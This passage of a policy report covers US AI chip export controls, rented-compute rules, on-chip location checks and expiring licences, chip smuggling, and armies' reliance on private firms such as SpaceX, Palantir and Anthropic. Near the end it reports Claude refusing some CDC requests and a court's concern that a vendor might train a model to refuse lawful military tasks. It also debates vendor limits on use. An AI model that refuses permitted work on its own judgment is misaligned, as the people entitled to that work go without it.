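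"Sovereign cloud" projects aim to provide more of that control. France and Germany launched Gaia-X in 2020 and spoke of European independence. It produced standards for sharing data and admitted American companies as members, but did not create a large European provider. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about 70 per cent of the European cloud market, and all European providers held about 15 per cent.

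The American companies now sell sovereign clouds themselves. Amazon opened one in Germany in January 2026, with European staff and separate equipment. Such a service could keep running if its connection to the United States were cut, but its parent company remains subject to American law. In France, companies under French control operate services based on Microsoft's and Google's technology. This gives better legal protection but leaves the services dependent on American software updates. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has gone further and moved its officials' email from Microsoft to open-source software, which anyone may inspect, modify and run. These alternatives work for email and documents but are much harder to provide for advanced AI, which needs chips that few companies can supply. The American government has also tried to stop some foreigners from renting those chips remotely.

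Singh and Sengupta's model helps explain why most countries accept some dependence. A government chooses a degree of openness, O, between 0 (isolation) and 1 (full participation in international networks). The benefit is g ln(1 + kO), so each further step adds less, and the cost of exposure is pO. Let α be the weight the government gives to sovereignty and λ its sensitivity to risk. Setting the extra benefit equal to the extra cost gives

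O = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

With invented values of α = 0.5, g = 1, k = 4, λ = 1 and p = 0.5, the best level of openness is 0.75. If a trusted ally begins to use its hubs as weapons and the government decides that p has doubled, the best level falls to 0.25. Complete isolation is best only when p reaches 2, four times its original value. These results are only illustrative, and real governments cannot adjust their openness so smoothly, since moving a hospital system or a bank takes years. But the model explains why Europe complains about American providers and spends money on alternatives, yet keeps using the American ones.

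### From coercion to rule

Every use of a chokepoint gives other countries a reason to avoid the hub. Farrell and Newman thought the greatest risk to American network power was that allies would leave, since European countries control important hubs and could build credible alternatives. In a later essay, *Weaponized Interdependence and Networked Coercion*, they wrote that they had not foreseen how dramatically the changes they described would accelerate. Efforts to avoid the hubs have so far weakened American control of payments and data only slightly, because the habits and costs that created the hubs also keep users there.

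The two powers also interfere with each other. When a state has a bank disconnected from SWIFT, the bank stops producing SWIFT records, so the state can no longer see its payments. The countries with the fewest connections are the hardest to threaten with disconnection. SWIFT disconnected the last North Korean banks in 2017, and North Korea's government has since enlarged its nuclear arsenal and stolen billions of dollars in cryptocurrency.

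None of the governments in these cases lost command of its soldiers or police. Iran could still jail opponents after 2012, and Russia could still conscript men after 2022, because both paid their soldiers and police in their own currency through domestic banks. By Weber's test, a foreign power that can freeze a central bank's reserves has great influence over a state but no share in its monopoly on force.

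A single global authority would need to turn that influence into obedience and stop anyone from building a second hub. The United States could not stop China from building one because the computers, the staff and the police who protect them are all in China.

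## Control of AI chips and rented computing, 2022 to 2026

Advanced AI chips are much harder to copy than a payment network, which China could build a second version of with ordinary computers and programmers. Only a few companies in the world have the machines and skills to make the chips. Since October 2022 the United States has used this to keep the best chips out of China. Since 19 November 2026 it has also required licences for much of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

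### Why chips are easier to control than data or algorithms

An AI developer needs data for a model to learn from, algorithms that determine how it learns, and compute to run them. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that compute is the easiest of these to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is very concentrated.

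Outsiders can detect large AI projects and estimate their size because the projects need thousands of chips in one place, with heavy power lines and cooling equipment. *Huawei Horinger*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements to estimate the size of a data centre that the Chinese company Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. It concludes that the computers there can draw 170 megawatts and have the computing power of 81,000 H100s. Researchers use the H100, a chip that the leading American designer, Nvidia, released in 2022, as a common unit of computing power.

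Chips are excludable because a seller can refuse to hand one over, and a chip can be in only one place at a time. Anyone who obtains a data file or a trained model can copy it endlessly, and its owner cannot get it back. Compute is quantifiable because an official can count chips and multiply by their published speed. No similar measure exists for the quality of a dataset or an algorithm. This total is only a rough guide to what the chips can do because, as Epoch AI points out, a chip's usefulness depends on the work its owner gives it.

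Sastry and colleagues thought governments could use these properties to see who was building large AI systems, direct chips towards some projects, and enforce limits on others. Their examples included an international register of chips, physical limits on how many chips an owner can wire together, and a requirement that several parties agree before a large training run begins. The nineteen co-authors disagreed about which of these measures would be desirable, and warned that such controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power. They also noted that a small, specialised military model might need too little compute for these measures to detect it.

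### From lithography machines to data centres

A chip factory prints circuits on silicon with light, and finer circuits need shorter wavelengths. The most advanced factories rely on machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML buys the mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and makes the light sources in California. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to export these machines to China. Chinese factories use an older generation of machines and expose the same layer several times, which is slower and ruins more chips.

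An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside it to keep it supplied with data. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of this memory, and Micron in the United States makes most of the rest. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). TSMC began making advanced AI chips in Arizona in 2025, but most of its production is still in Taiwan.

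| Stage | Main companies | Home countries |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | United States, China |
| Large data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | United States |

Nvidia's designs account for more than 60 per cent of the world's AI compute. Nvidia owns no factories and depends on TSMC, which depends on ASML, Japanese suppliers of chemicals and silicon, and American equipment and design software.

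The United States extends its control along this chain through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to a chip made abroad if its maker uses certain American technology or software. Nearly every advanced chip factory does, so TSMC needs American permission to make a powerful AI chip for a Chinese customer, even though neither company is American and the chip never enters the United States.

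### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to give the newest estimates of where AI compute has gone. Since 2022, 72 per cent has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Ownership of AI compute is about as concentrated as its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The American government owns very little, so its power over compute is mostly legal authority over companies. Many AI developers rent the chips they use rather than own them.

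The world's stock of chips is growing so fast that a country cut off from new ones soon falls behind. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, three-fifths of all the computing power ever sold was sold in the past year. If China obtained no new chips, its share of the world total would fall from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent after one year and 1.6 per cent after two.

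Chips are quite unlike the uranium of the 1946 plan. A country that hid uranium could use it decades later, but a hoard of chips loses most of its value relative to newer chips in a few years. A second source of chips is also harder to find than a second source of ore, because only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used to produce the most advanced chips.

### American rules from 2022 to 2025

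*Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) describes how the present controls began. On 7 October 2022 the bureau, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, restricted sales to China of advanced chips, computers containing them, and equipment for making them. It revised the rules a year later. The bureau has since explained that it intended both versions to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture chips important for military advantage.

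The rules measure a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. This is the number of trillions of operations the chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. It does half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

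The 2022 rule covered chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower connections. The 2023 revision dropped the connection-speed test, so both chips needed a licence. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a TPP of about 2,370 but plenty of fast memory, making it good for running large models but poor for training them. In December 2024 the bureau added high-bandwidth memory itself to the list, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes.

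The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last days in office. The rule came closer than any other American rule to rationing the world's compute. It divided countries into tiers, and would have let eighteen close allies and partners buy advanced chips freely, limited how many most other countries could import, and barred sales to countries under an American arms embargo. It would also have restricted exports of the trained parameters, or weights, of the most powerful unpublished models. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

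The Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then allowed them in July in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, according to Business Today's *Three affairs, one resignation*. In December the president said Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself before 2028 or 2029.

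These reversals weaken the idea that a single determined actor controls the chokepoint. Nvidia wanted the sales, the Treasury stood to collect a share, and many members of Congress wanted a ban. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) reported that even under the controls, customers headquartered in China accounted for 7.9 billion dollars, about 8 per cent, of Nvidia's revenue in the three months to 26 July 2026.

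### Computing rented in third countries

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips could lawfully rent them in Malaysia and use them over the internet. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such rentals supplied 24 per cent of China's AI computing power.

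The Commerce Department closed most of this gap with an interim final rule, which takes effect before public comment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. A scandal partly explains the timing. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the best-known opponent of chip controls, had resigned on 12 November after reports about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed. The department had investigated Megaspeed, a Nvidia customer in Singapore, over possible smuggling. Neither Huang nor Nvidia was accused of smuggling, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November with the president's help.

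Under the rule, anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know the centre provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in China, wherever its own office is.

A supplier selling servers to a data centre in Japan, for example, has to ask who the data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the supplier must presume that a licence is necessary. Dividing the chips among several sites does not avoid the limit if the sites are linked and share their work, and renting through an intermediary does not avoid it either. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a data centre whose non-Chinese customer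 is training a model for a Chinese company.

The licence requirement still applies after the chips are sold. A data centre that buys chips for Japanese customers and later rents them to a Chinese customer needs a licence for the change. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees, if the company files a report. Alibaba and ByteDance use rented chips for such work but also develop advanced models, so the exemption may help them less than it appears to.

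Exporters now also need a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American. They also need one for the United Arab Emirates, except for deals among companies the department has approved in advance. Chip factories anywhere in the world need a licence to deliver certain advanced chips to designers the department has not approved, which affects designers in Israel as well as in China. The rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

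The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is low for the industry. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 750 of them. Voice of America's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which implies a TPP of some 36,000 each. OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4 in 2022, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10^25 operations. At 40 per cent of their top speed on 16-bit numbers, 750 H100s would need a little over two years to perform that many. A Chinese company below the limit can therefore run a useful service or adapt an existing model, but it cannot train a leading one.

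Companies that do not need all their chips in one network can get around the limit. A company might rent 700 H100s from each of fifty unconnected data centres and use the 35,000 chips to serve customers, since each copy of a model can work separately. The company could not easily use them for one large training run, in which the chips must exchange results constantly.

The November rule claims broad jurisdiction over computing hardware outside the United States, much as the CLOUD Act does over data. The United States now claims a say in what a Malaysian company does with machines it already owns in Malaysia. American police cannot enter a data centre there, so enforcement depends on fines, prosecution of people the United States can reach, and the threat of refusing future chips. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department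 may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Lawyers expect disputes, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the department's statements contestable, particularly those about whether earlier rules already applied to existing data centres that serve Chinese companies.

The early effects went in the direction the department wanted. A day after the rule took effect, a Dubai data-centre operator that serves Alibaba gave up its deposit on a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia. Some operators had foreseen the change and written contracts that let them drop Chinese customers if American law required it. Others may find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China.

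### China's response and its hold on minerals

On 17 November China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* quoted a Foreign Ministry spokesman calling the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". Two days later President Xi received President Trump warmly in Shenzhen, and on 24 November China extended a minerals concession to the United States.

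China also has leverage, because it supplies much of the world with certain materials used in chips, magnets and weapons. In 2025 it produced 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In December 2024, the day after the American rule on memory chips, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven rare earth elements, which manufacturers need for strong magnets. Within weeks, Ford ran out of magnets and had to stop a car factory in Chicago.

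In October 2025 China announced a broader rule that copied the American method. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the goods' value. Trump and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea at the end of the month, and China suspended the new rule and the mineral ban for a year. The threat to mineral supplies had helped persuade the United States to back down.

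In November 2026, China made a short concession by keeping its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony suspended until 27 January 2027. Its pause on the wider rare earth controls runs out on 10 January. In Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund pointed out that exporters still need licences and may not sell to American military users. Economists and scholars interviewed in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* thought China was holding back because the Trump administration was divided and the president was the member most open to a deal.

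China's leverage over minerals acts faster than American leverage over chips, because a shortage of magnets can stop a factory within weeks, while a shortage of chips slows research over years. But other countries have deposits of most of these minerals, and China's advantage lies mainly in refining, which they could learn or revive at some cost. Its leverage will therefore probably weaken sooner than ASML's or TSMC's. For now, the United States cannot tighten chip controls without risking its own industry. It issued the November rule anyway, which suggests that the American government either thought China would not retaliate or was willing to take the chance.

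### Locating a chip and switching it off

An exporter loses control of a chip once a buyer has it. Several researchers have proposed on-chip controls, functions built into a chip that report its location or limit its use. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), suggested measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted server, in Singapore for instance, sends the chip a random number.
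2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker stored inside it, and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, so it knows that this chip answered and not another computer nearer by.
4. The server measures the time that has passed. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If the round trip took one millisecond, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away.

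A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but cannot make it seem nearer. Signals in glass fibre move at only two-thirds of the speed of light, cables do not run straight, and the chip needs time to sign its answer, so most measurements will be much less exact, but still exact enough for this purpose. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, and light needs more than 17 milliseconds for the round trip, so a chip that answers the Singapore server in 10 milliseconds cannot be in Shenzhen.

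The method fails if someone extracts a chip's secret key, because an ordinary computer in Singapore could then respond in place of a chip in China. It also reveals little about a chip whose owner has disconnected it from the internet.

An expiring licence would restrict a chip even if it were disconnected. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, describes one version. The chip leaves the factory with permission to perform a set number of operations, which it counts. Before the allowance runs out, the owner asks for another, and the licensing body can first check where the chip is and who has it. If it approves, it sends a signed permission that works only once and only on that chip. Without this permission, the chip slows down or stops. Counting operations is safer than setting an expiry date because the owner could tamper with the chip's clock.

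Such a system would give whoever issued the licences much more power than an export ban does. An export ban blocks new chips but leaves a country with the ones it has, while the issuer could shut down data centres that the country already relied on. Thieves and spies would also have a very strong incentive to steal the signing key.

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a "back door", citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia said its chips had no kill switches or back doors for remote control, and argued that adding them would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. Chinese officials nevertheless discouraged companies from buying the H20. In December Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed optional software that can estimate a chip's location from signal delays.

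US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require location verification in exported AI chips. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists it among several pending bills, along with the Remote Access Security Act, which concerns rented computing and passed the House of Representatives in January 2026. The November rule does much of what the second bill would do, but a president can withdraw a rule more easily than Congress can repeal a law. Neither bill would make chips depend on expiring licences.

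### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. The Institute for Progress put smuggling at about 22 per cent of China's compute in 2026. The two estimates are closer than they seem because Epoch AI counted only chips inside China. If 24 per cent of China's compute is rented abroad and 22 per cent is smuggled, smuggled chips make up about 29 per cent of the compute inside the country.

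Because smuggling is hidden, these figures rest on court cases, news reports and gaps in trade statistics. China recorded imports of 3.8 billion dollars' worth of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exports to China of only 0.6 billion. One American prosecution followed an inspection in December 2025, when an export-control officer visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check a company's servers. According to the indictment, the company had bought at least 510 million dollars' worth of servers and showed the officer dummies carrying stickers peeled from the real machines, which it had sent to China.

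Enforcement has been limited. In 2025 the United States had eight export control officers for the whole world, including one for all of Southeast Asia. It expected to have 20 by the end of 2026 and could have 65 a year later if Congress approves the money. The officers depend on local governments, which usually cooperate because they want American business.

Smuggling matters a great deal to China but much less to the global balance of computing power. Stanford HAI puts global AI capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled capacity is about 4 per cent of the total. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Epoch AI judges smuggling unlikely to bring in the millions of chips that Chinese companies would need to come close to the largest American companies.

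### Chips made in China

Huawei is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia, and its worst shortage is of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese memory factories expand. Over the same period, the computing power Nvidia gets from each gigabyte of memory should rise from nearly 3 times Huawei's to 9 times. Nvidia would therefore produce about 99 times (11 × 9) as much computing power as Huawei in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could buy at home that year, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

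Other estimates are similar. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would produce computing power equal to between 62,000 and 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for American companies. Most of these calculations come from organisations that favour export controls or from Epoch AI, and all depend on guesses about factories that publish little. The estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more to change the conclusion for the next two years.

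The chip controls are less reliable in the longer term. Huawei plans to stack circuits vertically from 2030 to make up for its older lithography, and the controls have guaranteed Chinese chipmakers a market at home. Estimates of how long a rival will take to catch up can also be badly wrong, as General Groves's forecast about the Soviet bomb was.

### Better algorithms and published models

An embargo on chips cannot stop developers from finding ways to use fewer of them. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued for two years, 750 H100s could do what takes 6,000 today, and a threshold fixed at 12,000,000 TPP would restrict much less than it does now. In a recent example from Stanford HAI, the small open model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched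 Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many parameters, on several tests.

Shortages have also pushed Chinese developers towards efficiency. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026) reports that they have relaxed some accuracy requirements to save time and cost. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) accuses them of also training their models on the answers of American ones, which would give them some of the benefit of American compute without importing chips.

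However, more efficient algorithms help everyone, and a company with ten times the chips can use them on all of its chips. Better algorithms therefore make it harder to prevent a country from gaining any particular AI ability, but they do much less to narrow the gap between the country with the most chips and the rest.

Open-weight models spread abilities fastest, because developers publish the trained parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run them. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models of any kind. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Once a developer has published a model, no government can recall it, and countries that could not have trained it can use it immediately. Hardware still limits how many copies a country can run. A police force with a few hundred chips could use a good model to read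 selected messages, but reading everyone's messages would take far more chips.

### How much any one state controls

The United States has more control over AI hardware than any other country. Its companies design most of the chips and own most of the data centres, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea cannot easily do without its equipment and software. But it could not produce a leading AI chip alone, and neither could the Netherlands, Taiwan or South Korea. Each of the four can withhold something essential to production. If the Netherlands stopped servicing ASML's machines or Taiwan's factories closed, American companies would run short of chips too.

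American control therefore depends on allies who have mostly agreed with its aims or given way to its pressure. They have had good reasons to do so, including American military protection and the size of the American market. They went along with restrictions on China, but when the Diffusion Rule threatened to limit how many chips friendly countries could buy, several of them protested, and the rule was later dropped. A government that tried to use the supply chain against everyone would be acting against the countries that keep it running. American control is also vulnerable because most of the fabrication takes place in Taiwan, which China claims and could blockade. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the supply of semiconductors. This gives China a reason to hesitate, but both countries would suffer badly.

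The controls have had a large effect on China's hardware but a modest one on its models. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, yet researchers in both countries estimate that Chinese models are only about six months behind. Rented and smuggled chips partly explain why the lag is not larger, as do shared research and published models. The lag could grow as the newest data centres come into use and if the November rule holds. Nobody can observe how Chinese models would compare without the controls, so we cannot be confident that the controls caused even the six-month lag.

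A state that controls chip sales can slow a rival, and at the present rate of growth, a few years of strict enforcement could leave that rival with a very small share of the world's compute. But the state still cannot control how the rival uses the chips it has. To do that, it would need to sell chips that stop working when it withdraws permission. China's reaction in 2025 to the suspicion that chips had this feature suggests that the state's strongest rivals would refuse to buy them.

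## Armies that depend on private companies' computing, 2022 to 2026

The American government can stop Nvidia from selling chips to China, but its own armed forces rent much of their computing and software from private companies, and other armies rent from the same companies. Since 2022 some of these companies have refused to let an army use their systems for a particular purpose, and the army's options have depended on what the company still controlled. A company that runs a live network can cut off a user in the middle of a battle, while one that has delivered a finished product can only decline to supply the next version.

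### Starlink in Ukraine

About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's forces used. Two days later a Ukrainian minister asked Elon Musk for help on Twitter, and within hours Musk's company SpaceX switched on its satellite internet service, Starlink, in Ukraine. Soldiers were soon using it to direct artillery and fly drones.

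SpaceX decided where Ukraine's Starlink terminals worked. In September 2022 Ukraine asked it to extend coverage to Crimea so that naval drones could attack the Russian fleet. Elon Musk refused, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered coverage shut off around Kherson in September 2022, while Ukrainian troops were advancing there. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to limit the use of Starlink to control drones.

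Ukraine had no authority over SpaceX, an American company, and no comparable network to switch to, so it kept using Starlink, and Poland paid about 50 million dollars a year towards the cost. The United States had more influence. In June 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract for the Ukrainian service, which obliged SpaceX to provide what it had previously provided as a favour. Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting Ukraine off while pressing it for a minerals deal, which Musk denied. A year later SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry began blocking terminals that were not on an approved list, which cut off many Russian units that had been using smuggled ones.

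The refusal over Crimea is the clearest case of a company deciding whether a state could carry out an attack. The European Union has since ordered its own network of about 290 satellites but does not expect full service until around 2030.

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two Israeli news outlets reported that Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for the Israeli army, had stored recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands and Ireland. Sources told the reporters that officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes.

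Microsoft checked its own business records because, it said, it did not read its customers' files. On 25 September it announced that it had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Brad Smith, the company's president, said Microsoft did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft's other work for Israel, including cybersecurity, continued.

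The withdrawal probably had little effect on Unit 8200. According to the *Guardian*, the unit moved the recordings within days of the August article and planned to put them on Amazon's servers. An Israeli official said the army had lost no operational capability. Leaked documents reported that autumn indicate that Israel's 2021 cloud contract with Google and Amazon forbids the companies to cut off government bodies, even for breaking their usual terms. Microsoft controlled its own servers but relied on journalists to find out what Unit 8200 had stored on them.

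### Maven in the war with Iran

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to develop software that picks out objects in drone video. Google worked on it, but after thousands of its employees protested, the company said in 2018 that it would not renew its contract. Other firms took over, chiefly Palantir, an American data-analysis company. Palantir's Maven Smart System puts satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports on one map, suggests targets and helps officers match them with weapons. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on its main Maven contract from $480 million to almost $1.3 billion.

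The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command said it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The *Washington Post* reported that Maven, with help from an AI model called Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The military confirmed it was using advanced AI tools and said humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The military did not publish how long officers spent on each target, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the officers checked the software's suggestions.

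Palantir refused none of the Pentagon's requests, and the Pentagon became more committed to the company. Reuters reported in March that the deputy defence secretary had ordered Palantir's Maven system to be made a permanent programme with stable funding. Barrett-Taylor and Ford argue that a government cannot dismiss a platform provider as it could a mercenary, because too much else runs on the provider's systems. This applies more to Palantir each year, as more officers train on Maven and more data passes through it.

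### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the American AI company that makes Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to 200 million dollars. The terms of use for the military were looser than those for the public and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the use of weapons that kill without human control.

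In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine these records into a profile of almost anyone.

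At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Lin observed that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger, while the second implied it was essential to national security.

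Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and said no military contractor could do any business with it. Within hours OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The bombing of Iran began the next day, and the military still used Claude in the war, according to a CNBC report summarised in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

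The Pentagon's written case rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government retreated from this claim in court. Anthropic showed that a deployed model does not change, and that the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see what the military asks it. Anthropic's two limits were contract terms it had no technical means to enforce. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would need to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. If he was right, the company wanted a part in some urgent decisions, though Lin found no evidence that it had sought a wider role.

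### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so the company challenged it in two courts. In California, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The law in her case defined a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that Anthropic did not meet this definition. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

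A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that this law "hinges on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would design Claude to refuse military tasks. The ruling depended heavily on the words "otherwise manipulate" in the statute, which the majority took to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, a manufacturer that openly builds limits into its product can be a security risk. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest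 and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The judges were partly considering different kinds of control. Lin stressed that Anthropic could not interfere with a model after delivery, while the appeals court worried about what the company might train into it beforehand. The court's worry is more realistic. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic arranged a suitable version. But the Pentagon tests each new model before use, and Lin noted that the Pentagon had never explained why those tests would miss such refusals.

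Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

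### The case against a company veto

Hegseth argues that voters choose the people who command the armed forces but not the heads of technology companies. Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, so a supplier that adds its own prohibitions takes part of that decision away from them. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that a vendor cannot keep control over lawful uses of a system that a mission depends on. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration, but the argument does not depend on who is president.

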